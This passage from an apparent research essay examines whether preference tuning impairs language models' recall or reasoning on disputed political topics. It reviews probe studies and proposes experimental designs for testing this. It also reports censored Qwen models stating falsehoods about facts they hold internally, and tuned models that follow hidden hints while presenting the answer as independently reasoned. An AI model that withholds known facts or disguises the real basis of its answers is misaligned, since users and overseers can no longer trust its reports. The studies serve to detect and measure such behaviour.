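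In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) give better evidence that the models know the facts. They wrote questions on 12 sensitive topics, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and kept those on which a Qwen3 model was least accurate. The final test had 90 questions and more than 1,500 checked facts. Two Qwen3 models often stated falsehoods but sometimes answered correctly.

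Ten ordinary answers per question from the smaller model included 26% of the facts. Under the most effective condition that Casademunt and colleagues tried, its answers included 73%. None of their methods supplied information about the sensitive topics, so the model must already have contained the additional facts. Three much larger Chinese models also became more truthful. No method removed every falsehood. The questions favoured subjects on which the model sometimes answered truthfully, so the share of withheld facts may be lower on other subjects.

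The researchers also showed each Qwen model its own answers, presented as another model's work. The models judged whether these answers were truthful almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. But when they asked the smaller Qwen model directly whether its last answer had been inaccurate, it said yes more often after truthful answers than after false ones. A tester who asked only the direct question would have concluded that the model could not tell its true answers from its false ones.

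Letting the models think before answering made little difference to their honesty, although thinking does help models recall neutral facts. If the same holds for reasoning, a model that leaves out a political argument even after thinking at length could still be able to make it.

Recognising a sensitive topic does not determine how a model answers questions about it. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) describes four models that answered the same kinds of sensitive question very differently, although probes identified sensitive topics about equally well in all four, with accuracies between 93.8% and 99.0%. In the outputs that people reviewed, Qwen2.5-7B produced propaganda 94% of the time, while GLM-4-9B gave accurate answers 88% of the time. The probe results show that a model represents the topic, but they don't show that it has stored the facts about what happened.

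Refusals can also disappear without the answers becoming more truthful. Frank found that in one family of models, refusals fell from 25% to zero over three generations while the answers moved closer to the official account, so a study that counted only refusals would have reported an improvement.

At least for a model's usual answers, these results conflict with the critics' claim that recall stays intact. They match the earlier example in which raters punish the correct fact. But the developers of these models had legal reasons to restrict particular answers, and none of these studies compares a model before and after preference-based fine-tuning. The studies therefore show what training can do to recall on a disputed subject, but they don't measure the effect of ordinary human preferences.

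### A partisan signal before and after tuning

In *The Neutral Mask*, the study closest to the critics' concern with politics, Tam (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Tam concludes that tuning leaves the model's partisan structure in place and only disconnects it from the answers.

The study relies on a probe from Tam's earlier work, trained on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to tell Republicans from Democrats. It read the tuned model's activations at layer 18 of 32. A randomly chosen Republican tweet scored higher than a randomly chosen Democratic one 93.5% of the time. The score is

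$$s=h\cdot\hat\omega$$

where *h* is the list of 4,096 activations for a piece of text and ω̂ is the direction the probe learned. Positive scores indicate text that resembles Republican tweets, and negative scores indicate text that resembles Democratic ones.

Tam then gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences on political issues, history, science and everyday matters. The base model's scores ranged from −0.5 to 1.253. The tuned model's ranged from −0.011 to 0.388, less than a quarter as wide. The standard deviation, which depends less on one or two extreme prompts, fell from 0.235 to 0.07.

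The completions changed as well. The base model predicted a disaster for the American people when given "Medicare for All would", and completed "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The tuned model described the Medicare proposal neutrally and called abortion a complex and sensitive topic before listing arguments on each side.

To help explain the scores, Tam used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time (here, 64 of 32,768 for each input). Tam identified five features with recognisable policy content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy on abortion and guns, by reading the tweets that activated them most strongly. These features were active on some of the 84 prompts in the base model, but all five were at zero on every prompt in the tuned model.

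In the last experiment, Tam pushed the layer 18 activations of both the base and tuned models along the direction of a chosen feature while the models completed 12 prompts. When Tam used the anti-Biden feature, the base model's output described federal diversity programmes as "a joke", while the tuned model's output still described what the programmes are designed to do. The probe's scores moved by exactly the same amount in both models. Tam takes this as evidence that the internal representation still responds, but that tuning has stopped it from affecting the text.

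### How strong is the case for disconnection?

The equal shifts in score are not evidence for this conclusion, because they follow from arithmetic. If *d̂* is the feature's direction and α the strength of the push, then the change in score is

$$(h+\alpha\hat d)\cdot\hat\omega-h\cdot\hat\omega=\alpha\,\hat d\cdot\hat\omega.$$

The activations *h* cancel, so the shift would be the same for any model, even one that knew nothing about politics. For the anti-Biden feature, the shift is 0.73 at α = 3 and 1.46 at α = 6, whichever version of the model is steered. Tam acknowledges that the shifts depend only on this product, but still cites them as a sign that the representations respond.

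The difference in the text is evidence, since the same push changed one model's writing and not the other's, but it may show only that the tuned model needs a stronger push. At α = 6, pushing along the feature moved the score about an eighth as far as pushing along the probe's direction. In Tam's earlier study, pushing the tuned model along the probe's direction changed the politics of its text and sometimes reversed its stance. So tuning can't have cut the path completely, and "weakened" describes the result better than "severed".

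The shrinking range is also hard to interpret because the probe was trained on the tuned model. Tam points out that the base model's scores on this probe should not be read as partisan leanings. The base model might represent party along a different direction, and its wide range might reflect something else. A researcher could settle this by training a second probe on the base model and comparing the two, much as Du and colleagues did for truth in the same pair of models.

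Even in the tuned model, the score measures more than politics. It averaged 0.169 over the 84 prompts, about twice the average for Republican tweets, although the text was neutral. Tam traces most of this to the average position of the congressional tweets and to a feature for formal, list-like writing, which happened to be more common among the Republican tweets. That feature contributed the most on 83 of the 84 prompts.

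A change of format might therefore explain some of the narrowing. If the tuned model received the prompts as chat messages, its activations would all be recorded just after the same standard markers, so they would resemble one another whatever the subject. That would also help explain why the tuned model used only 244 features across all the prompts, compared with the base model's 706.

The inactivity of the five policy features after fine-tuning is less striking than it sounds, because they were rarely active in the base model either. There, one responded to the prompt about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Another responded to six prompts, including ones about a healthy breakfast, saving for retirement and buying a car.

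The study also doesn't isolate preference training, because Meta's tuning combined SFT with DPO. SFT on balanced example answers could teach the same neutral style, though Tam describes the difference between the versions as preference-based alignment. A 2024 study of toxic language by Andrew Lee and others provides better evidence about DPO itself. It found that a model trained with DPO kept the components that promote toxic text and learned to bypass them.

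One small model from 2024 is a narrow base for a general conclusion, as Tam says. The study also includes no reasoning task, which is a bigger limitation for the critics' claim. The prompt "Abortion access in America should be" invites an opinion, and a model that stops volunteering opinions may be just as good at checking an argument. The model seems to retain a record of how each party's politicians write after tuning, which makes it plausible that other political abilities survive too. But it could still have become worse at judging whether a conclusion about the death penalty follows from its premises.

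### Conclusions fixed in advance

If a model settles on an answer before it starts to reason, its written reasoning is a poor guide to what it can do. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) looked for signs of this in three tuned models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 3 4B. They used multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks covering general knowledge, algebra, school science and common sense. Each model answered every question once without a hint and then again with hints towards each option. A hint could be an expert's opinion, an answer the model had supposedly already given, or a tag in the prompt marking the "correct" choice.

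They called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option. They left out responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint, so the remaining ones presented the new answer as if the model had worked it out. The models resisted hints most often in algebra and followed them much more often on common-sense questions, where there is more room to argue for any answer. Disputed subjects probably offer at least as much room.

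Mirtaheri and Belkin then trained a more flexible, non-linear probe on the activations from just before the first word of reasoning to predict whether the response would be motivated. It scored between 65% and 82% on the measure used for Tam's probe, where guessing gives 50%. This measure is the chance that a randomly chosen motivated case ranks above a randomly chosen other case. On the harder task of telling motivated responses from those that would have matched the hint anyway, the probe did about as well as GPT-5 nano, which had read all of the written reasoning. A probe applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5 nano.

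In one example, Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to follow the hint through Qwen's reasoning on general-knowledge questions. At layer 20, a probe identified the hinted option 99% of the time at the start of the reasoning and 95% of the time at the end. In between, its accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its final answer.

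These scores show that the outcome is partly predictable, but not that it is always fixed. A model that is unsure of an answer is more likely to follow a hint, so the probe may be detecting uncertainty rather than a decision already made. Mirtaheri and Belkin don't know which features their probes rely on, or whether those features cause the behaviour. They also didn't test base models or disputed questions, so the results can't show that preference training produces the habit. Howe and Carroll found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to justify the conclusions that the training rewards, which suggests that preference training could produce it.

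The hints provide a clear case of suppression. When a model answered correctly without a hint but justified a wrong option with one, it had the ability to answer correctly and didn't use it. More room to reason would not necessarily help, since the model might write a longer justification of the wrong answer.

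## What experiment would separate an effect on reasoning from an effect on recall?

To separate the two effects, a researcher would have to measure recall and reasoning, on both neutral and disputed topics, just before and after preference training. No published study appears to do all of this. Psychologists have tried part of this design on people by changing the topic of a problem while keeping its numbers the same.

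### Skin cream and gun control

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, gave each of 1,111 American adults one small table of invented results and asked what it showed. Some people saw a trial of a new cream for skin rashes, and others saw a comparison of crime in cities that had and had not banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers swapped the column headings for some people, so each topic had one version in which the cream or ban worked and one in which it backfired.

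*Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* illustrates this kind of problem with the following figures.

| | Crime increased | Crime decreased |
|---|---|---|
| Cities with gun control | 223 | 75 |
| Cities without gun control | 107 | 21 |

Crime rose in 75% of the cities with gun control (223 of 298) and in 84% of those without it (107 of 128), so the table favours gun control. People often conclude the opposite because 223 is more than 107. Comparing 223 with 75, the number of cities with gun control where crime did not rise, is also misleading, because it ignores the cities without gun control. Kahan and colleagues chose their numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

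Most people (59%) got the problem wrong. Their politics made no meaningful difference when the problem was about skin cream, but when it was about guns, they did better if the right answer suited their politics. That gap was about 25 percentage points among people with low numeracy (the ability and inclination to reason with numbers) and about 45 points among people with high numeracy.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people checked the figures properly only when the obvious answer was unwelcome. In the terms used here, that would be suppression. However, the 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so its size was very uncertain.

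### What held up in later studies

The effect of politics on accuracy has held up better than the claim about numeracy. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample*, used the same numbers with 2,355 people and five topics, including gun control, immigration and taxation. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to be right when the result suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost the same amount whether or not the result suited them. On gun control, the gap was 19 points among less numerate people and 2 points among more numerate people, which is the reverse of the original pattern but could be due to chance.

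Stagnaro and colleagues list ten earlier replications, of which one (in Australia) succeeded, six failed and three had mixed results. The dispute was partly about what counts as a replication, a question that a guest post on Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project website (2017) raised about one of the failures. Members of the original team had also argued that small, unrepresentative samples might explain the failures, so Stagnaro and colleagues used a representative panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable.

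Baker, Patel and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*, gave 1,202 people six problems each. Two had answers that suited liberals, two had answers that suited conservatives, and two were not political. People again did better when the answer suited their politics, regardless of their numeracy or how hard the numbers were.

Their tables were less demanding than the original ones because of an oversight. In one of the harder versions, 25 patients who used the cream got better and 7 got worse, while 32 of those who didn't use it got better and 18 got worse. Anyone who compared only the 25 with the 7 would correctly conclude that the cream helped. The easier tables should have made political bias harder to detect, but it still appeared.

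A charged subject does not always produce bias, though. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* tested 1,114 people on topics such as masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans on any of them. On some topics, accuracy depended strongly on whether the right answer was "increase" or "decrease". A tester who used only one version of each problem could easily mistake this for an effect of the subject.

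Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, showed each person the same problem twice, using a table about Muslim prayer rooms and support for Islamic extremism. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding percentages to the table, which did part of the calculation for people, reduced it substantially. Similarly, if a language model misreads a table about guns but reads it correctly once the percentages are added, it probably failed at the calculation rather than rejecting the result.

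Payment can also help. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 2*, describes a study by Khanna and Sood in which paying for correct answers reduced the bias of highly numerate people when they interpreted a gun-control table. Some of them could evidently do the calculation but had not bothered. Kahan is less impressed by studies that paid people to answer factual quiz questions, because a quiz tests recall and doesn't show how people reason about new evidence. The original experiment measured only reasoning.

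None of this proves that people were defending their political side. Druckman and McGrath (2018) point out in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation* that people who want the truth can respond differently to the same evidence because they trust different sources. Baker and colleagues add that some people may answer "Is this true?" when the researcher has asked "What do these data show?" A test for language models can avoid much of this problem by using questions about whether a conclusion follows from stated premises, since the answers don't depend on whether the premises are credible.

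### Adding recall and training

An experiment needs to test a language model on both recall and reasoning questions, before and after tuning. Two kinds of task, two kinds of subject and two points in training make eight combinations, or cells. Statisticians call a design that covers every combination a factorial design.

The "before" model should be the SFT version that preference training starts from, because a comparison with the base model would also include the effects of SFT.

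The items should come in families that share a logical form. In the example below, all three arguments are valid, and the tester asks only whether the conclusion follows. The recall questions cover the facts that the arguments use as premises.

| Subject | Reasoning item | Recall items |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | If a coastline were enough to make a US state more densely populated than the country as a whole, every coastal state would be. Oregon has a coastline but is less densely populated. So a coastline is not enough. | Does Oregon have a coastline? Is it more densely populated than the country as a whole? |
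| Disputed, unwelcome to supporters of the death penalty | If having the death penalty were enough to keep a state's murder rate below the national rate, every state with it would be below. Louisiana has it but has a higher murder rate. So having it is not enough. | Does Louisiana have the death penalty? Is its murder rate below the national rate? |
| Disputed, unwelcome to opponents | If abolishing the death penalty were enough to keep a state's murder rate below the national rate, every state without it would be below. New Mexico has abolished it but has a higher murder rate. So abolishing it is not enough. | Has New Mexico abolished the death penalty? Is its murder rate below the national rate? |

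The reasoning items supply every premise, so a model that can't recall whether Louisiana has the death penalty can still answer correctly. The tester asks the recall questions in separate conversations so that the model can't copy the answers from the premises. Every question has a yes-or-no answer, so guessing earns the same score on both tasks.

The premises have to be real so that the experiment can also test whether the model recalls them. Kahan and colleagues invented their data, which is a good way to stop people from relying on memory but rules out a recall test. Real premises carry a small risk that the model has seen the whole argument before, so a researcher might add some reasoning items about invented places and leave them out of the comparison with recall.

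Each family also needs invalid arguments. For example, Idaho has the death penalty and a murder rate below the national rate, but it doesn't follow that the death penalty is enough to keep the rate low. If half the arguments in each cell are invalid, a model that always answers "no" scores 50% in every cell.

Making the conclusions equally unwelcome to both sides is harder. Baker and colleagues found a larger bias among liberals than among conservatives, possibly because their items threatened liberals more. The death penalty conclusions above may also be too mild, since a thoughtful supporter could accept that it isn't enough on its own. Researchers could ask supporters and opponents to rate how unwelcome they find each conclusion and keep only the pairs with similar ratings.

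Balancing the items creates a problem of its own, because average accuracy can hide a partisan lean. Suppose an unbiased model gets 70% of every kind of argument right. A biased version becomes readier to accept conclusions that opponents of the death penalty like, and less ready to accept conclusions that supporters like:

| Argument | Conclusion opponents like | Conclusion supporters like |
|---|---|---|
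| Valid | 85% right | 55% right |
| Invalid | 55% right | 85% right |

The average is still 70%. Finding this bias requires comparing how often the model accepts each side's conclusions, whether or not they follow. Here it accepts 65% of the conclusions that opponents like (the average of 85% and 45%) and 35% of those that supporters like. The critics' claim about the model's reasoning would be true of bias but not of overall accuracy, so a researcher should report both accuracy and acceptance rates.

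### The training arms

A before-and-after comparison shows that something changed during the preference stage, but not which feature of the stage mattered. To find out, researchers could train several copies of one SFT model, itself made from a single base model, in different ways. Each way of training is an arm of the experiment:

- **SFT only.** The model learns to imitate the preferred answers from a set of comparisons on disputed subjects, and never sees the rejected ones.
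- **Neutral preferences.** The model learns from comparisons of answers about subjects such as cooking, gardening and software.
- **Disputed preferences.** The model learns from comparisons of answers about subjects such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty.
- **Shuffled labels.** The model learns from the same disputed pairs, but a coin toss decides which answer in each pair counts as preferred.

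The arms should use the same number of examples, answers of similar length and the same training settings. A difference in settings, such as the learning rate, could easily have a larger effect than a difference in subject.

The shuffled arm shows what happens when a model trains on disputed text without any consistent preference. Let *d* be the difference between the implicit scores that DPO gives to the two answers in a pair. If each answer is equally likely to get the "preferred" label, the expected loss is

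$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-d).$$

The average loss is lowest at *d* = 0, where training begins, and rises from 0.693 to about 0.813 at *d* = 1. On average, random labels therefore don't push the model towards either answer, so any harm must come from side effects, such as memorising individual labels. Training on shuffled labels will probably change the model less than training on real preferences, so the researchers should also compare versions with equal KL divergence from the SFT model.

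The combination of arms that show a selective loss would point to its cause.

| Arms that lose reasoning on disputed subjects | Likeliest cause |
|---|---|
| Disputed preferences only | What the raters preferred on disputed subjects |
| Disputed and neutral preferences | Preference training on any subject |
| Disputed preferences and SFT only | Learning from the content of the preferred answers |
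| Disputed preferences and shuffled labels | Training on disputed text, whatever the labels |
| All four | Further training of any kind |

Another arm of the experiment would test the mechanism behind the critics' claim by using the same disputed pairs, but with labels from judges who reward the sounder argument regardless of its conclusion. According to the earlier worked example, reasoning suffers only when judges reward a welcome conclusion more than a sound argument, so this arm should show no loss and perhaps a gain. If reasoning got worse here too, the judges' preference for welcome conclusions would not explain the loss.

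Each arm also needs several random seeds, because chance features of training can change a model's biases, as they did in the cross-tuning experiment. Suppose the measured loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even with unlimited test questions, the standard error of a difference between two arms would be about 3.3 points with three seeds each and 1.8 points with ten.

### Cheaper versions

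Researchers could start by giving the same items to the published SFT and DPO versions of Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, which are already trained. This would show whether reasoning on disputed subjects got worse during an ordinary preference stage. It couldn't show why, because each project's preference data cover many subjects at once and a single published version can't be used to measure variation between seeds.

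A middle option is to rerun only the preference stage on the published Olmo 3 SFT model. Researchers could sort the published comparisons into neutral and disputed ones, shuffle some of the labels and train the separate arms without paying for pretraining. But a general collection may contain too few disputed comparisons, in which case they would have to gather more.

### The triple difference

The eight cells produce a single number that measures the critics' claim. In the following example, the scores are invented percentages.

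| Items | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, neutral | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| Recall, disputed | 78 | 77 | −1 |
| Reasoning, neutral | 70 | 72 | +2 |
| Reasoning, disputed | 66 | 58 | −8 |

Reasoning on disputed subjects fell by 8 points while reasoning on neutral subjects rose by 2, so the disputed items did 10 points worse than the neutral trend. Recall fell by 1 point on both kinds of subject, so the same comparison for recall gives zero. The triple difference is the comparison for reasoning minus the comparison for recall:

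$$T=(\Delta_{\text{reason, disp}}-\Delta_{\text{reason, neut}})-(\Delta_{\text{recall, disp}}-\Delta_{\text{recall, neut}})$$

Each Δ is a change from before tuning to after it. Here *T* = (−8 − 2) − (−1 − (−1)) = −10 points.

Each subtraction removes a different explanation. Subtracting the earlier scores removes any weakness the model had before tuning, such as its 4-point disadvantage on disputed reasoning. Subtracting the neutral changes removes a loss that affects all reasoning equally. Subtracting the recall changes removes a loss that affects everything about disputed subjects, as might happen if the model had learned to refuse all political questions. If disputed recall had also fallen by 9 points, from 78 to 69, *T* would be only −2, although the damage to reasoning would be just as large.

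The result is also uncertain, because each score comes from a limited number of questions. With *n* independent items per cell and a score of *p* (written as a proportion), the variance of the score is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The variances of all eight scores add up, so the standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(T)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{8}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{n}}.$$

With 500 items per cell, the standard error for the scores in the table is about 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval then runs from roughly −21 to +1, so even a 10-point effect could be due to chance. With 2,000 items per cell, the standard error is about 2.8 points and the interval runs from about −15.5 to −4.5.

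These figures assume that the tester uses different items before and after tuning. Using the same items is better, because a hard question tends to be hard both times, and its difficulty cancels out in the change. Suppose that, out of 500 disputed reasoning items, the model now gets 60 wrong that it used to get right and 20 right that it used to get wrong. The net change is still −8 points, but only those 80 items contribute to it. Its standard error is about 1.8 points, compared with 3.1 for two separate sets of 500.

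Testing the same items before and after tuning reduces the standard error of the triple difference. With 500 items per row, it falls from 5.6 to about 3.5 points if answers before and after tuning correlate at 0.6 in every row. Researchers also have to write only 2,000 items instead of 4,000.

If researchers make 500 items by putting ten different states into each of 50 templates, the items may not be independent, because a model that misunderstands one template may get all ten of its items wrong. It is safer to calculate the triple difference within each family of items from the same template and base the standard error on how much that difference varies between families.

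### Using a conclusion as a premise

A model might pass the validity test and still fail to use its own conclusions. Hoffman reported that Claude failed this way in his chats about missile strikes. A carry-forward test would measure this failure by having a model derive a conclusion and then asking it a new question that depends on that conclusion.

In the death penalty example, the model first works out that having the death penalty isn't enough to keep a state's murder rate below the national rate. The tester then describes a promise in a campaign leaflet that bringing back the death penalty alone will be enough, and asks whether the promise is consistent with that conclusion. The correct answer is no. In the neutral chain, a developer promises that a coastline alone will be enough to make a state densely populated.

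A wrong answer to the second question might mean only that the question was hard. The tester therefore needs a control in which the prompt supplies the conclusion the model would otherwise have to derive. The scores below are again invented and include only chains in which the model got the first step right.

| Chain | Conclusion supplied | Conclusion derived by the model | Cost of carrying it forward |
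|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 86% | 82% | 4 points |
| Disputed | 84% | 67% | 17 points |

Carrying the conclusion forward lowers the model's score by 13 points more on disputed chains than on undisputed ones. To find how much of this extra drop came from preference training, the tester would run the same chains on the SFT model. If the extra drop was already 5 points there, preference training added only 8. For a fair comparison, the tester should use only chains whose first step both versions get right.

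Research on model editing has developed similar tests. An editor might change a model's weights so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, then ask which country the tower is in. A model can repeat the new fact and still answer "France", which shows that the change didn't spread to its consequences. The same approach suggests four follow-up questions for a derived conclusion:

| Test | Question | Right answer |
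|---|---|---|
| Restating | Is having the death penalty enough to keep a state's murder rate below the national rate? | No |
| Drawing a consequence | Is the leaflet's promise consistent with that? | No |
| Combining with a new fact | A state has just brought back the death penalty. Does that alone guarantee a murder rate below the national one? | No |
| Not going too far | Does it follow that the death penalty has no effect on murder? | No |

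The last question matters because a model that applies a conclusion too broadly is also reasoning badly. An actual test would reword some of the questions so that "yes" is the right answer about half the time. If a model can restate the conclusion but doesn't use it, the problem is its reasoning, not its recall of the earlier step. Testers could also put several unrelated questions between the two steps to see whether the model loses disputed conclusions faster than neutral ones.

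Unlike an edited fact, a derived conclusion stays in the conversation, where the model can reread it. A failure to use it is therefore more surprising, and a success would show only that the model can use a conclusion within one conversation.

### Single and double dissociation

If reasoning on disputed subjects falls and recall stays the same, neuropsychologists would call the result a single dissociation, meaning that one ability is impaired while another is intact. Reasoning may simply be more fragile than recall, so this result wouldn't show that training damaged something specific to reasoning. If both tasks depend on the same general ability, a slight loss of that ability might lower the harder task's score by 8 points and the easier one's by only 1.

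The neutral reasoning items partly answer this objection, because they have the same logical form as the disputed ones and didn't get worse in the worked example. Anyone who blames fragility would have to explain why disputed arguments are more fragile than neutral ones. That is possible, since the model in the example was already worse at the disputed arguments before tuning.

The opposite case would be much stronger evidence. Suppose another training arm lowers recall on disputed subjects by 15 points and reasoning by only 1. Together, the two results form a double dissociation:

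| Training | Change in disputed recall | Change in disputed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed preferences | −1 | −8 |
| Training to deny certain facts | −15 | −1 |

A single shared ability can't easily explain both rows. If it did, the arm whose recall fell by 15 points must have lost far more of that ability than the arm whose recall fell by 1. Its reasoning should therefore have fallen by more than the other arm's 8 points, but it fell by only 1.

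Researchers could try to produce the second row by rewarding answers that deny or withhold particular facts, much as some Chinese models withhold facts about the Tiananmen Square protests. The reasoning items would then supply those same facts as premises. But a model that has learned to deny a fact may also refuse to reason from it. In that case both scores would fall, and the experiment would provide little evidence about whether training can impair one ability without the other.

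Even a double dissociation wouldn't prove that the network has separate components for recall and reasoning. One arm of the experiment might have taught the model to hedge when given a political argument, and the other to say "no" when given a particular fact. Both would be habits of answering, so the researchers would still have to test the model in other ways to find out whether it had lost either ability.

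The same approach could test whether reasoning about disputed subjects is more vulnerable than reasoning about neutral ones. An arm could reward unsound arguments about coastlines and population density while leaving political subjects alone. If reasoning about neutral subjects then declined as much as reasoning about disputed subjects does in the other arm, political subjects would not be unusually vulnerable. The damage would depend on which conclusions the raters rewarded, and disputed subjects would suffer more in practice only because raters have stronger feelings about them.

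## What else could produce the same pattern of scores?

A large negative triple difference would fit the critics' claim without proving it. The tuned model might have become worse at following the answer format, or more likely to hedge on political questions. The disputed items might have been harder from the start, so that a small general decline in ability lowered scores more on those items. Researchers can control for each of these, though some of the controls introduce new problems.

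### Practice with the test

Training a model on a kind of question raises its scores on that kind, and can raise reasoning scores more than knowledge scores. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 56 base models on MMLU, which mainly tests knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. For the same amount of pretraining computation, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The larger gain on GSM8K may reflect training on similar questions rather than a general improvement in pretraining that helped reasoning most.

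The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their developers had apparently already included similar material in pretraining. Some, including those of Qwen and OLMo 1.7, say they add instruction data at that stage.

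Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the practice only to copies of the older models. The copies' scores rose by about 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, which was similar to the original gap. When both the copies and the originals received further practice, the difference disappeared.

Memorised test questions are a less likely explanation. On two other tests, the newer models were well ahead when the researchers listed the possible answers and asked the model to pick one. They had no significant lead on the same questions when the researchers instead scored each answer by the probability the model assigned it as a continuation of the question. The newer models therefore seem to be better at handling multiple choice.

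Practice at answering questions may hide a real loss, especially when a base model is compared with a finished assistant that has seen many questions and answers in post-training. The two are also used to different formats. The base model was trained on ordinary text, while the assistant was fine-tuned on conversations with special markers around each message, and either may score poorly in the other's format. Comparing the SFT version with the preference-tuned version avoids most of these problems, because both have learned to answer questions in the same format.

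Preference training can make a model worse at handling a test's format. To check for this, a tester could give the versions from before and after preference training the same short practice on arguments about invented places, then test both on the disputed arguments. If the loss disappears, format or habit probably caused it. But practice can also reteach a lost skill, so the tester should report the scores from before the practice too.

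Recall also depends on the form of the question. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tested the same facts in several forms during pretraining. The model became competent at completing sentences and filling in blanks by 70,000 training steps, at open questions by 85,000 and at multiple choice by 99,000. It became competent at verifying stated facts only in a later stage of pretraining. The yes-or-no recall questions in the proposed experiment resemble verification, so a tester should also ask for the same facts with open questions.

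### Labels and answer formats

Relabeling the answer options can reverse a model's apparent moral views. Oh and Demberg used dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. Llama 2 7B first chose between options labeled "Case 1" and "Case 2". When the labels were changed to "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose "(B)" or gave no valid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences reversed.

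Some of those preferences came from how an earlier study ordered the options. When the choice was between people and pets, the option that saved the pets was "Case 1" about 75% of the time, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to prefer pets. Oh and Demberg fixed this by making each kind of victim equally likely to appear in either position.

Versions of OLMo from before and after DPO were also tested on the balanced dilemmas. The SFT version chose "Case 2" 99.0% of the time and the DPO version 95.8%. This comparison isolates the preference stage, but it could not have detected damage to moral reasoning, because the answers barely depended on who would die.

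Including some easy items in the same format is a useful control. In Oh and Demberg's easy cases, one option killed pedestrians and the other spared them. Averaged over several wordings, Llama 3.1 70B got 99% of these right when the options had "Case" labels and 94% when they had letters. On the real dilemmas, it gave the same answer to all 16 wordings only 12.6% of the time.

Oh and Demberg conclude that the larger models understood the task but could not reason reliably about morality. The easy cases don't quite establish this, because the dilemmas have no agreed answer and a small rewording might change the choice of any model that has no strong preference between the two groups. Testing the models on close decisions about something neutral, such as which of two similar crops to plant, would show whether the instability is specific to moral questions.

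Format can also explain part of a drop in scores after preference training. In *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*, Yang, Jia and colleagues (2025) first trained Llama 3 8B on eight sets of common-sense questions. They then trained it on general conversations with SFT, applied one of several preference methods, and retested it on the common-sense questions. KTO, SimPO and R-DPO in the table are alternatives to standard DPO.

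| Version | Average over eight sets | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 85.0% | 74.2% |
| After SFT and DPO | 83.8% | 73.0% |
| After SFT and KTO | 76.2% | 44.5% |
| After SFT and SimPO | 70.5% | 33.6% |
| After SFT and R-DPO | 70.4% | 25.3% |

The R-DPO model scored 25.3% on BoolQ, where guessing yes or no would get about half the questions right. This suggests that many of its answers were not in a form the marking accepted. If the answers in an accepted form were still right 74.2% of the time, the model gave such answers to only about a third of the questions.

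Yang and colleagues read some of the answers and found models stating the content of an option instead of choosing it, or replying "Sorry, I don't know." They describe this as forgetting the format of the task. A marker can give credit for the first kind of answer if it states the content of the right option. The second could mean that the model had lost the knowledge or only that it had learned to be cautious.

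### Forced choices and open questions

Many studies of political bias make a model choose from a list, and its choice may differ from what it writes when it answers freely. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) examined the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions with two degrees of agreement, two of disagreement and no neutral option. Ten of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed had used prompts designed to force a choice. Without such a prompt, four of the ten models they tested never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant model gave one only 76% of the time.

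They then asked GPT-3.5 and a version of Mistral 7B to take a clear stance in an open format, such as a blog post or podcast. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model usually agreed when choosing from the list but usually disagreed when writing freely. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any proposition. This pattern looks more like a habit of agreeing with listed statements than a consistent set of political opinions. A tuning stage that strengthened this habit could move a model's position on the test without changing its political opinions.

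Wording also mattered within the list format. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to state its opinion instead of asking how it perceived each proposition, its position shifted by more than the gap between the test's 2020 placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump.

Tam suggests that the left-leaning results of earlier studies may come from the forced choice. Other work gives some reason to take those results seriously. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test by citing a study in which models leaned the same way on many questionnaires. *MillStone* (2025) cites another in which models, especially large ones, gave fairly consistent value judgements across wordings and types of question. But the questionnaires could agree because they share a format, so the first finding is weak evidence about open-ended answers.

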